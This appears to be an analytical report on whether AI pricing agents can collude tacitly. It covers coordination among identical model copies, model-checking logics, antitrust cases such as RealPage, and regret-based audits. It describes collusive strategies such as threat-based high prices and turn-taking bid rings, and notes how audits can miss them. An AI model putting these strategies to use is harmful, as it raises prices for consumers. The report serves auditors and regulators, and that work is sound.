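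| | Attack at the same hour, five or six | Exactly one of two firms bids |
|---|---|---|
| Common-knowledge test | pass | pass |
| Identical copies, same input, no randomness | always succeed | never succeed |
| Identical copies, independent fair coins | succeed half the time | succeed half the time |
| Copies whose inputs differ by one known label | can always succeed | can always succeed |

A single label is enough to let copies of a program act differently. If one copy is labelled "bidder 1" in its input and the other "bidder 2", their shared rule can assign the odd months to bidder 1. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on the DivvyBench benchmark. In one competitive setting, agents with identical descriptions and no random variation succeeded 0.7 percent of the time, however good their reasoning method was. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*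 (2026) finds that, in a game that requires agents to act differently, agents that share one policy and see the same things cannot reach the best payoff without randomness.

Language models are poor at supplying that randomness. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93 percent of the time even when told to differ. They differed more often when told to write a long list of answers and pick one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also made copies differ more often but made them worse at matching. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which copies of a model moved against each other in lanes. When the model's own answers kept repeating, using a die from outside the model made the traffic flow much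 more smoothly.

Groups can have the same difficulty over many rounds. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), most groups of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B failed a shared guessing task. The agents never divided the work. When the group's guess was too high, they overcorrected and made it too low, then too high again.

Repetition helps copies coordinate if they can use their own history. Suppose two bidders each toss a fair coin every month to decide whether to bid, until exactly one of them does. Their records then differ, and the rule "if you bid last month, sit out this month, and if you sat out, bid" makes them take turns, although both still run the same program. The chance that they are still tossing coins after ten months is (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If each bids with a probability of 90 percent instead, the chance is about 14 percent.

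Copies are therefore a more immediate worry in markets where the goal is a common high price than in those where bidders must take turns. But in real deployments, rival firms' agents rarely receive identical inputs. Each agent's inputs are likely to include its firm's name, costs and past sales, any of which could serve as the label.

### What a neural network can tell apart

It was clear which situations the robber in front of the safe could not tell apart, but there are at least three ways to define this for a neural network, and they can give different results.

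The simplest way to decide whether two histories look alike to a network is to check whether they produce exactly the same input. This fits the logic well, because a network can't respond to a difference that isn't in its input. But the test may separate histories that the network treats the same way. For example, an agent that receives 100 rounds of prices can in principle distinguish a price of 1.791 in round 12 from a price of 1.792, but it may behave the same way in both cases.

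If an analyst instead treated two histories as alike whenever the network responds to both in the same way, every policy would be uniform by definition, because uniformity only requires a policy to act the same way in histories that count as alike. The relation would also change with each policy, whereas ATL needs a fixed relation before the search for strategies begins.

The third way is to look inside the network, for instance by training a second program to identify the situation from the network's internal signals. The result depends on how good the second program is and on how large a difference must be to count. Suppose two situations count as alike when their signals differ by less than some small amount. Then situation A may be like B, and B like C, while A and C are clearly different. The logics used here assume that this cannot happen for a single agent. Chains of small differences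 could also link almost all situations, as with the ship's mast. The neighbourhood would then be enormous, and the agents would fail the test for almost any goal that depends on the situation.

Comparing inputs is the best choice for questions about ability, because it shows the limit of what any policy could do with the information. It still requires care about what goes into the input. Hayler and colleagues changed the wording of Cat & Dog from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", and in another version translated the rules into German. The payoffs stayed the same, but the models' choices changed. Some models that wrote programs relied on alphabetical order, which can reverse in translation, since "cat" comes before "dog" but the German *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

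A game structure that treats these versions as one state will therefore contain agents that seem to break the uniformity rule. To fix this, the analyst has to make the wording part of the state. A seller does not normally see its rivals' prompts, so the neighbourhood then has to include every prompt a rival might have written.

### Shared seeds and later updates

Many learned policies choose at random, and their coordination depends on whether their random draws are independent. Two generals who toss separate coins match only half the time. If both compute the "coin toss" from the same seed, such as the date, they match every time, although each general's choices look random on their own. A game structure has to include the seed as something both agents observe. An analyst who models the two policies as independent coins will underestimate how often they coordinate.

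A shared seed does not help identical copies take different roles, because copies with the same inputs and the same random draws act alike. They need separate seeds or a label. The vendor that supplies both agents' software decides which they get, perhaps without thinking about coordination.

Policies can also change after deployment. If an agent keeps learning from its own sales, its learning rule can in principle be treated as part of its strategy, because a strategy with perfect recall may depend on the whole history. An update from the vendor, however, replaces the strategy from outside, and the market's history may not show the change.

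If a vendor updates only one of two agents that trained together, the pair may coordinate as poorly as Hanabi players from separate training runs. If the vendor updates every customer's agent at once, they could all switch to a new convention on the same day. Any finding about what a group of agents can do therefore applies only to the versions the auditor examined. The partner's type also matters. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner, prices fell closer to the competitive level.

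### Not knowing who is in the coalition

ATL formulas name the coalition's members in advance, but a deployed pricing agent may not know whether its rival runs the same software, a different vendor's product or a spreadsheet. An analyst can represent this uncertainty by adding states in which the rival is an outsider. If the plan must also keep both prices high in those states, even a slight doubt about the rival makes the formula false, because ATL allows outsiders to take any available action.

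Sellers need less certainty than that. Suppose a seller in the market with prices of 1.47, 1.66 and 1.92 has a discount factor of 0.95. With probability m, its rival posts 1.92 under the threat of a permanent return to 1.47. Otherwise, the rival always posts 1.47. The seller can follow the same threat strategy or post 1.47 from the start. The table gives the seller's total discounted profit.

| Seller's plan | Rival follows the threat strategy | Rival always posts 1.47 |
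|---|---|---|
| Open at 1.92, return to 1.47 if the rival does not match | 675 | 435.5 |
| Always post 1.47 | 460.5 | 446 |

Opening with a high price loses a patient seller 10.5 if the rival is an outsider and gains it 214.5 if the rival goes along. If m is the probability that the rival goes along, opening high is worthwhile when 214.5m ≥ 10.5(1 − m), so m must be at least about 0.047, or roughly one in twenty. At that probability, undercutting the rival at 1.66 in the first round and then posting 1.47 is no better than opening high.

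Each seller can then tell from the first round of prices what kind of rival it has. If the prices don't make this clear, agents may have other ways to find out. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that some language-model agents can identify a willing partner without knowing in advance who it is.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

A defender of the common-knowledge approach can reply to much of this that knowledge in these logics depends only on which situations look alike to an agent, not on inner reasoning. Halpern and Moses count only situations that the agents' rules can produce. By this definition, even a simple machine can know things, and an analyst can ascribe knowledge to a pair of policies without examining how either network reasons.

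When two policies have trained together, both agents follow their policies in every course of events that the pair can produce, so it is common knowledge, in this sense, that they do. If the pair never fails, it is also common knowledge that it succeeds. The pair then meets the second condition of the repaired test without either agent doing any reasoning.

This is correct as a point about definitions, and it avoids arguments about machine minds that no experiment could settle. But whether the policies count as having common knowledge depends on which courses of events the analyst lists. If the analyst adds some in which one policy meets a stranger that at first looks the same as its usual partner, the common knowledge disappears, although neither policy has changed and the original pair plays exactly as before. For policies that will meet many partners, it is hard to say which list is right.

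The ascription also comes too late to be of much use. The analyst needs both policies to list what the pair can produce, and anyone who has both can run them together and count how often they succeed. The original test was meant to be more valuable, because it would give a prediction from the structure of the market before anyone examined the agents.

An auditor learns more from swapping partners than from ascribing knowledge to the agents. The auditor can run two sellers' agents together in a simulated market, then replace one with a separately trained agent that has the same goal and receives the same data. If the original pair coordinates much better, as the Hanabi players from a single training run did, their shared training is probably the reason. If the new pair keeps prices just as high, the agents don't depend on a private convention. They may be following a focal point, a habit common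 to many models, or a simple rule such as never charging less than 1.80.

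## Whether the test can be computed

An auditor needs access to the agents to test them by swapping their partners. The common-knowledge test was meant to be usable before then, using only the structure of the market. In the examples so far, a person could check whether the formula holds with a small table, but a real market would need a program.

Logicians call the program's task model checking. The program takes a game structure, a state and a formula, and decides whether the formula is true in that state. The auditor has to supply all three, including a complete game structure for the market. Jamroga and Ågotnes note that an infinite structure can be an input only if someone finds a finite way to represent it.

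### How memory and information affect the cost

Model checking is fast in plain ATL, where every agent sees everything. Its running time is proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G high, the program starts with the states in which prices are high. It then repeatedly deletes any state from which the coalition cannot force the next state to be one that remains, until there are no more to delete. The formula is true in the remaining states.

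The number of transitions can be very large. A model of two sellers who each choose among three prices and see last round's prices has 10 states, including the start, and 90 transitions. With ten such sellers, it has 59,050 states and about 3.5 billion transitions.

Working backwards in this way fails when agents have partial information. Whichever code the banker sets, the robber then has a uniform strategy that keeps him out of jail. A program that worked backwards would give the result that he also has one before the code is set. He doesn't, because the strategies for different codes require different actions in front of the same safe. The program therefore has to search for whole strategies instead of building one a step at a time.

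For memoryless agents with partial information, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions about whether a quickly checkable solution exists. When the formula contains a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, it is enough to ask one such question, namely whether some uniform joint strategy wins from every state in the neighbourhood. A proposed strategy can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. The result covers Jonker's logic and ATOL, including their common-knowledge modes, so by this measure common knowledge is no harder to check than mutual knowledge.

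In practice, the number of strategies matters more than the complexity class. In the two-seller market with ten states, each seller has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 memoryless strategies, so there are about 3.5 billion possible pairs of strategies. If the sellers also see the previous round's prices, the market has 91 states and each seller has about 10⁴³ strategies.

When agents have perfect recall, no algorithm can check the formula in every finite structure. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, and other logicians repeated it for years before Dima and Ţiplea published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

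### Two agents who spell out a computation

The proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine has a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. It halts when no rule applies. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt.

For any Turing machine, Dima and Ţiplea build a game with three agents and an error state. Agents 1 and 2 can avoid the error forever exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could check ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok in every structure would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The formula has the same form as "these two sellers can keep the price at or above 1.80".

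Agent 3 decides which part of the tape a play of the game follows: a single cell, or the border between two neighbouring cells. Each of the other agents notices only one kind of event in these opening moves, and they notice different kinds. As a result, agent 1 can't tell a cell from the border on its right, and agent 2 can't tell a border from the cell on its right:

cell 1 –1– border –2– cell 2 –1– border –2– cell 3 –1– …

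Suppose that the head is on cell 2 and the machine is in internal state q. Its rule is to move right and switch to q′. Two rounds of the game reproduce this move:

1. In a play that follows cell 2, agent 1 has to choose the action "q, q′, right", because anything else leads to the error state.
2. Agent 1 can't distinguish this play from one that follows the border on the right, so it does the same there. The state of the border now records the move.
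3. In the next round, agent 2 has to choose "q, q′, right" at the border to avoid the error.
4. Agent 2 can't distinguish the border from cell 3, so it does the same at cell 3, and the head arrives there in state q′.

For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. Where nothing is happening, both must stay idle. A joint strategy that never leads to the error must therefore reproduce the machine's whole run. If the machine halts, the agents have no safe action at the cell where it stops. Agent 3 can start a play at any cell, however far along the tape, and the agents remember histories of any length, so a small game structure can encode a computation of any size.

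The strategy is easy to follow when it exists, since the agents only have to simulate the machine. But no algorithm can determine in every case whether it exists.

Dima and Ţiplea wrote their proof for what this report calls the objective reading. It also holds for the common-knowledge reading if both agents can recognise the starting state, because the neighbourhood then contains only that state and the two readings agree. In their game, the agents can mistake the starting state for others, but this can be fixed by adding a mark to it that both can see. The rest of the proof is unaffected, because every play begins in that state and never returns to it, so the mark does not help any agent tell two plays apart.

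Because the problem is undecidable, no single method works for every market. An analyst can still settle particular cases. For example, the strategy "always post 1.92" is enough to settle the pricing market.

Diaconu and Dima proved that model checking with perfect recall is also undecidable under their stricter condition, which requires members to act alike throughout the coalition's common knowledge. Each agent in their construction has only one action, so there are no strategies to search for, and the difficulty comes entirely from a chain of records that the agents cannot tell apart. Agent 1 cannot tell a record of the machine's current situation from a record of its next move, and agent 2 cannot tell the record of that move from a record of the situation it leads to. Following the chain amounts to running the machine.

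### Replacing a market with a simpler model

An analyst would naturally try to shrink a large market before checking it, but the smaller model might not give the same answers. Suppose the analyst cares only about whether anyone has posted less than 1.92 in the market with three prices. Four states are then enough instead of ten. Each state records only whether each seller's last price was high or low, and the start can count as high for both.

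These two structures are bisimilar, meaning each can match the other step by step. For a coalition A, Belardinelli and colleagues define this by pairing histories. Paired histories must end with the same basic facts. If a member of A could mistake a history h for another history h′, the member must also be able to mistake h's partner for some history paired with h′. And for every strategy A has across a neighbourhood in one structure, A must have a strategy across the paired neighbourhood in the other that leads only to matching results.

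Hennessy and Milner proved in 1980 that two systems, of a simpler kind than those considered here, satisfy the same formulas exactly when they are bisimilar. Belardinelli and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the common-knowledge reading. It covers formulas in which A is the only coalition, and it requires an extra operator, "yesterday", that refers to the previous step.

One direction of the theorem holds for all three readings. Bisimilar structures satisfy the same formulas, so an analyst who has shown that a small model is bisimilar to the market can safely use the model instead. The converse holds only for the common-knowledge reading. If the small model is not bisimilar to the market, some formula is true in one and false in the other, and checking that formula on the model gives the wrong answer for the market.

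To show that the other readings lack this property, Belardinelli and colleagues recall a pair of structures in which two agents have three actions each and might be in any of four states. In the first structure, one pair of actions succeeds from all four states. In the second, every uniform strategy fails from at least one of them. Under the objective and subjective readings, every formula gets the same answer in both structures. Only the common-knowledge reading distinguishes them, and this difference matters to agents who cannot talk.

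No algorithm can decide in general whether two structures are bisimilar. The proof compares a version of the Turing machine game with a small fixed game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid the error only by always playing "ok". The two games are bisimilar exactly when the machine never halts. An analyst can still prove that a particular model is adequate by writing out the pairing, as with the four-state market, but can't rely on a program to do it.

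### Neighbourhoods that fill the whole model

The common-knowledge reading has a practical problem even for memoryless agents. In *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) looked for a way to improve a strategy piece by piece. The natural piece for a single agent is a set of states that the agent can't tell apart, and the equivalent for a coalition would be a common-knowledge neighbourhood. They decided against using these neighbourhoods because, in most models, the neighbourhood is the whole state space.

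In the bidding ring, the neighbourhood grows from four states with two firms to all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states with 20 firms, if each firm knows only whether its own cost is low or high. Two steps are enough to get from any state to any other, because firm 1 can't rule out any combination of the other firms' costs, and firm 2 can't rule out any cost for firm 1.

Listing a neighbourhood is easy, since a program only has to follow the links between states. Searching for one strategy that works across all of it takes far more computation. A neighbourhood of this size also makes the test very hard to pass. If it contains even one state in which the price has already dropped below 1.80, no strategy achieves "the price never falls below 1.80". The analyst can avoid that result by including only states in which the market could really start.

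### Markets that a program can handle

The Turing machine game works because each agent can see something the other can't, and because their uncertainty about each other can grow without limit. Logicians have found several kinds of structure in which this can't happen.

The kind of system most relevant to pricing has public actions. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, require that if the agents act differently in two states that one of them cannot tell apart, that agent can tell the resulting states apart. Every agent then sees every move and can be uncertain only about the initial state. Poker, bridge and many auctions have this form, as does a market with posted prices in which each seller has a fixed private cost.

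In such a market, two histories can look alike only if they contain the same moves. A history therefore amounts to a starting state plus a public list of moves, and a seller only has to track which starting states remain possible, a set that never grows. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues prove that model checking is decidable here even with perfect recall, under both the objective and the subjective readings. The same approach should work for the common-knowledge reading, because a neighbourhood can't contain more histories than there are starting states.

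They also show that a coalition that can achieve a goal in such a structure can do so with finite memory, which is encouraging for anyone who studies software. But the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for the rich language they use, so in the worst case the running time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. This is about four billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

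A market with secret discounts falls outside this class. So does one in which private costs change during the game, because those changes are chance moves that not everyone sees. The spectrum auctions fit better because every bid was public.

A second manageable kind of structure has a hierarchy of observation, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. For example, an online marketplace that sells its own goods might see all its rivals' data, while the rivals see only posted prices. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that model checking with perfect recall is decidable for structures of this kind. The common-knowledge neighbourhood is easy to find in them, because it contains just the histories that the least informed member of the coalition can't rule out.

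Dima, Enea and Guelev show in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* that model checking is also decidable when coalition members can act on everything they jointly know about the past, although no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. Passing this test doesn't establish that a group can collude tacitly, but a group that would fail even with pooled information also fails the common-knowledge test. The generals who don't know when the guard changes are such a group.

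Memoryless strategies give the opposite bound. At the start of a market, a group that passes the test without memory also passes it with perfect recall, since its members can ignore what they remember. Bidders who take turns by odd and even months, for example, pass without memory if the state shows the month. The memoryless and pooled-information checks are both decidable, so an auditor can run them first and face the undecidable problem only when their results differ. They differ for the ring that wants the cheaper firm to bid alone, which succeeds with pooled information and fails without it.

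Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg (2021), in *Knowledge-Based Strategies for Multi-Agent Teams Playing Against Nature*, limit how far the members reason about one another. They study teams that share a goal and cannot communicate. At the lowest level, an agent keeps track of the set of situations it considers possible. At the next, it also tracks what its teammates might consider possible, and so on. If the analyst fixes the number of levels, each agent has only finitely many states of knowledge, and a program can search for a winning strategy based on them. (Their algorithm also assumes that the team's pooled knowledge always identifies the actual state.)

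In some games, adding another level of knowledge eventually changes nothing. Gurov and colleagues can then compute common knowledge and decide whether any strategy based on these states of knowledge wins, however many levels it uses. In the remaining games, their approach can confirm that a team can win but may never confirm that it can't. This approach suits AI agents better than the full test does, because experiments can establish only a few levels of an agent's knowledge about its partner.

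### What the tools manage

Jamroga and Kurpiewski describe MCMAS as the state-of-the-art model checker for multi-agent systems. It stores large sets of states in compressed form but still checks uniform strategies one by one. Two prototypes, SMC and STV, are designed to avoid some of this work. STV includes the search method DominoDFS, which discards a partial strategy when another allows fewer possible outcomes.

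Jamroga and Kurpiewski's own method starts with a strategy that wins under full information, then repairs the places where an agent would act differently in states that look alike to it. They tested it on random structures and on drones that measure air pollution with faulty navigation, unpredictable wind and a limited battery. They ran ten cases of each kind, discarded those with no winning strategy even under full information, and stopped DominoDFS after 90 seconds.

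| Model | States | Cases where the repair method found a uniform winning strategy | DominoDFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, agent confuses few states | 1,000 | 100% | ran out of time |
| Random, agent confuses many states | 1,000 | 10% | ran out of time |
| One drone, 5 places | 330 | 60% | succeeded in 90% |
| One drone, 10 places | 10,648 | 60% | ran out of time |
| Two drones, 3 places | 667 | 60% | not tested |
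| Two drones, 5 places | 31,122 | 40% | not tested |

The repair method can show that a group is able to reach its goal. When it fails, a winning strategy may still exist, so the method can flag possible collusion but can't rule it out. The experiments were also easier than the common-knowledge test because the agents had no memory and the drones shared their data.

Lee's market is far beyond this scale. Even if each of the four sellers could post only three different prices, there would be about 10³⁸ possible price records for the last 20 periods, without counting sales figures or the sellers' notes to themselves.

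### Building the model for AI agents

To test a market run by language models, the auditor has to build a game structure for it, choosing which prices to treat as the same, what each agent's input reveals and what outsiders might do. Mistakes in these choices can cause false alarms, in which a group passes the test without having the kind of plan it checks for, or false clearances, in which a group has such a plan but fails.

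| Mistake in the model | Why the result changes | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see something that is hidden in reality | They can use more plans, and have fewer situations to cover | False alarm |
| The model omits something they see, such as the time of each bid | They seem unable to react to it | False clearance |
| It omits a situation that the agents consider possible | The plan has less to cover | False alarm |
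| It includes a situation that they could rule out | The plan has more to cover | False clearance |
| It merges actions that are different in reality | Some plans disappear | False clearance |
| It omits something outsiders could do, such as enter the market | Nobody disrupts the plan | False alarm |

Rounding shrinks a model by merging actions. An auditor who rounded the spectrum bids to the nearest thousand dollars would delete the last three digits, which carried USWest's signals. In the tender, an auditor who assumed that exactly one firm always has low costs would list only the states LH and HL. The ring would then pass the test with the rule "bid if your cost is low", even though that rule fails when both firms have low costs.

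A lemma about one-way matching in Belardinelli and colleagues' paper on bisimilarity shows how to limit such errors. If whatever the coalition does in the model can be matched in the market, a group that passes the test in the model also passes in the market. If the matching runs the other way, from the market to the model, a group that fails in the model also fails in the market.

An auditor could therefore build two models, a strict one that leaves out every doubtful ability and a generous one that includes them all. A pass in the strict model or a failure in the generous one would be reliable, provided the auditor had judged correctly which details make coordination easier. If the group failed the strict model but passed the generous one, the auditor would have to add detail or leave the question open. Inconclusive results could be common. STV has a method that similarly computes upper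 and lower bounds on the answer, and the two bounds never agreed in Jamroga and Kurpiewski's random structures with 1,000 states.

### Checking one policy or searching through all of them

Model checking gets much easier once the auditor has the agents' policies, because the program no longer has to search for a strategy. It fixes what the coalition does and checks whether any move by outsiders leads to a failure. If the coalition contains every agent and the policies make no random choices, the auditor can just run them.

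If two Q-learners have stopped learning and choose each price based on last round's pair of prices, the auditor can work out every price they will ever charge. With three possible prices, only nine pairs can occur, so some pair must come up twice within ten rounds, and from then on the prices repeat. Language models have far more internal detail and often choose at random, so the auditor would have to rely on samples. If prices stay high in 300 independent runs, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that prices fall in fewer than about one run in 100.

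Such a check shows what these two agents do, whereas ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ concerns what any agents in their position could do. If the two Q-learners keep prices high, a winning joint strategy exists, at least from the situation where they started. To show this under the common-knowledge reading, the auditor would have to start the same pair from every situation in the neighbourhood. If they let prices fall, the auditor has ruled out only one of the 3.5 billion pairs of memoryless strategies.

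## How courts and auditors decide instead

In price-fixing cases, courts look for an agreement, so the sellers' prices and the options open to them don't settle the case. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, trace how judges have interpreted it. In 1939 and 1946, the Supreme Court found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement. Courts later moved towards requiring one, and in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

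Judges have a practical reason for this. Sellers in a small market inevitably notice how rivals react to their prices. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for pricing that takes those reactions into account.

Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of an agreement, so courts let them prove one with parallel prices and additional facts, called plus factors, that tend to rule out independent action. Examples are secret meetings, exchanges of confidential data, and conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. The last is hard to use against patient sellers because, even without an agreement, they may pass up the gain from undercutting if they expect retaliation.

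European Union law covers slightly more, prohibiting "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the Court of Justice defined these as coordination that falls short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals do or expect them to do. In its 1993 *Woodpulp* judgment, the Court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else could plausibly explain them. Firms whose agents keep prices high after seeing only each other's public prices have therefore probably broken no law in the United States or the EU.

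### Is a "meeting of minds" common knowledge?

In its 1946 decision, the Supreme Court described a conspiracy as "a meeting of minds in an unlawful arrangement". That description resembles, in some cases closely, the second condition of the repaired test, which requires common knowledge that every member follows the same selection rule.

In the 1939 case, *Interstate Circuit*, the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films later. Each letter named all eight as addressees, so every distributor knew that the others had received the demand and that they knew this about one another. Most of the demands took effect. The Court held that knowing the plan called for joint action and taking part in it was enough.

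A European case from 2016, *Eturas*, involved Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message announcing a 3 percent limit on online discounts, then built the limit into the software. The Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency had colluded if it knew of the message and had not distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. Sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency had read it.

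Neither court required an endless chain of "she knows that he knows". English judges had considered such a chain in 1818, in *Adams v Lindsell*, a dispute about a contract made by post. They reasoned that if an acceptance had no force until it arrived, its sender could demand confirmation of its arrival, and "so it might go on ad infinitum". They decided that an acceptance takes effect once it is posted, so two people can have a contract without common knowledge of it.

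Common knowledge can also exist without an agreement. If all sellers have read the same software manual, they may have common knowledge that every agent rounds its price up, even though nobody has promised anything. It is also unclear who would have to have made the agreement. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of agent behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents intend anything. A prosecutor would have to look for an agreement among the people who deployed the agents.

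A larger difference is that the law punishes conduct rather than ability. Two petrol stations commit no offence by being able to keep their prices high. But American courts treat an agreement to fix prices as illegal even if the firms had no power to carry it out, so a group with no common-knowledge strategy for keeping prices high could still be guilty.

### Software for rents and hotel rooms

The best-known American case on pricing software is about shared data, not silent coordination. RealPage licenses software that recommends rents. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice, landlords gave RealPage confidential daily data on their leases, and its software used the data to recommend rents to their competitors. The government also alleges that landlords agreed with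 RealPage to align their prices by adopting the software, and that they understood it would likely have this effect. The allegation about their understanding concerns what each landlord knew, which is weaker than common knowledge.

RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025, on terms listed in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Any confidential data RealPage uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and the models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

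*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that the judge had approved RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice. In July, however, the Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers, still treated the entry of RealPage's judgment as a future event. Willow Bridge manages over 240,000 apartments. Its settlement, which contains no admission, would forbid it to agree "expressly or tacitly" with a competing landlord to use a particular pricing product, but this ban on tacit agreement does not extend to the choice of price.

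Renters brought their own lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of those lawsuits, according to a filing of 15 October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The states' case continues. In September 2026, a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had made their claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

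Modeled in a game structure, the settlement would reduce what each landlord can observe. This would block plans that depend on rivals' private vacancy data and make secret discounts harder to punish. But ⟨⟨landlords⟩⟩ G high would remain true, as it does when sellers can't see each other's prices.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against hotel guests who had sued over pricing software. Several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed the software from a company called Cendyn, and the guests did not allege that it pooled confidential data. The trial judge found no plausible case that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the guests did not appeal that finding. They argued instead that the licences themselves restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the licences left each hotel free to set its own prices. Rival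 firms that buy the same language model could make a similar defence.

California has made such cases easier to bring. Since January 2026, its Assembly Bill 325 has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and has prohibited anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others to adopt its prices. A shared algorithm here is one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. Under the law, a complaint under the state's main antitrust statute also needs only to make a conspiracy plausible, without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action, though plaintiffs must still eventually prove the conspiracy.

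### Auditing a seller for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose a test that needs no evidence of agreement. It requires each seller to charge prices that are profitable given what its rivals actually charged, which is one answer to Breyer's difficulty.

The test uses a quantity called calibrated regret, or swap regret. Suppose a seller with unit cost c posts price pₜ in round t, and would have sold xₜ(p) units at any other price p if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. A remapping σ replaces each price with another wherever it occurs, as in "whenever you posted 1.92, post 1.66". Regret is the average gain per round from the best remapping:

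max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)].

If two sellers in the market with prices of 1.47, 1.66 and 1.92 always post 1.92, one seller could raise its profit from 33.8 to 41.2 by posting 1.66 instead, so its regret is about 7.4. If both always post 1.47, neither could earn more by posting another price, so regret is zero.

Regret grows slowly as prices rise just above the competitive level, so the auditor has to choose carefully how much regret to permit. If both sellers post 1.66 and could have chosen any price, a seller that switched alone to its best alternative, about 1.55, would raise its profit only from 29.2 to 30.4. An auditor who tolerated regret of 5 percent of profit would pass both sellers, even though their prices are 13 percent above the competitive level.

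The audit checks each posted price separately because a seller may know something about its customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, seller 1 has a unit cost of 0.1 and seller 2 has one of 0.2. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but both sellers charge 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and offers them 0.30. The table gives seller 1's average profit per customer, calculated from these assumptions with seller 2's price held at 0.66.

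| Seller 1's prices | Profit |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.66 for the rest (the collusive plan) | 0.178 |
| One price for everyone, at the best level of about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.60 for the rest | 0.191 |
| 0.30 for low-value customers, about 0.52 for the rest | 0.197 |

A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit only with the profit from the best single price. Seller 1 has no regret by that measure and would pass. Calibrated regret keeps the discount in place and tests whether 0.66 was a good price for the remaining customers. It was not, and the regret is about 0.019.

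Later work supports the stricter measure. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes simulations in which two standard algorithms with low external regret reached competitive prices, but it also proves that some algorithms with low external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which one seller manipulates another's algorithm into charging high prices for much of the time. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and neither shows external regret in the long run.

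### What the auditor has to know

An auditor cannot observe what a seller would have sold at a price it did not post. The 2024 method requires the seller's algorithm to try every price occasionally and record the probability of each. If the algorithm posts 1.66 in one round in twenty, chosen at random, the auditor multiplies the sales in those rounds by twenty to estimate what the seller would have sold at 1.66 in every round. The 2025 version also works when a seller never posts some prices. For those prices, the auditor assumes the sales consistent with the data that would make the seller's regret highest. A language model does not normally record such probabilities, but an auditor could estimate them by running the model many times on the same input.

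The estimates may require a lot of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a number of rounds that is enough to pass sellers with regret up to a target r and fail those with more than 2r. It grows with the square of

(number of prices × highest price) ÷ (lowest probability of trying a price × r).

Halving either term in the divisor therefore quadruples the number of rounds. With three prices up to 1.92, a 5 percent chance of trying each, and a target of 0.03 per potential customer, the square is about 15 million, which must still be multiplied by a factor that the theorem leaves partly unspecified. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, since this is an upper bound. Even so, the audit looks better suited to a website that sets a price for each visitor than to a shop that changes its prices once a day.

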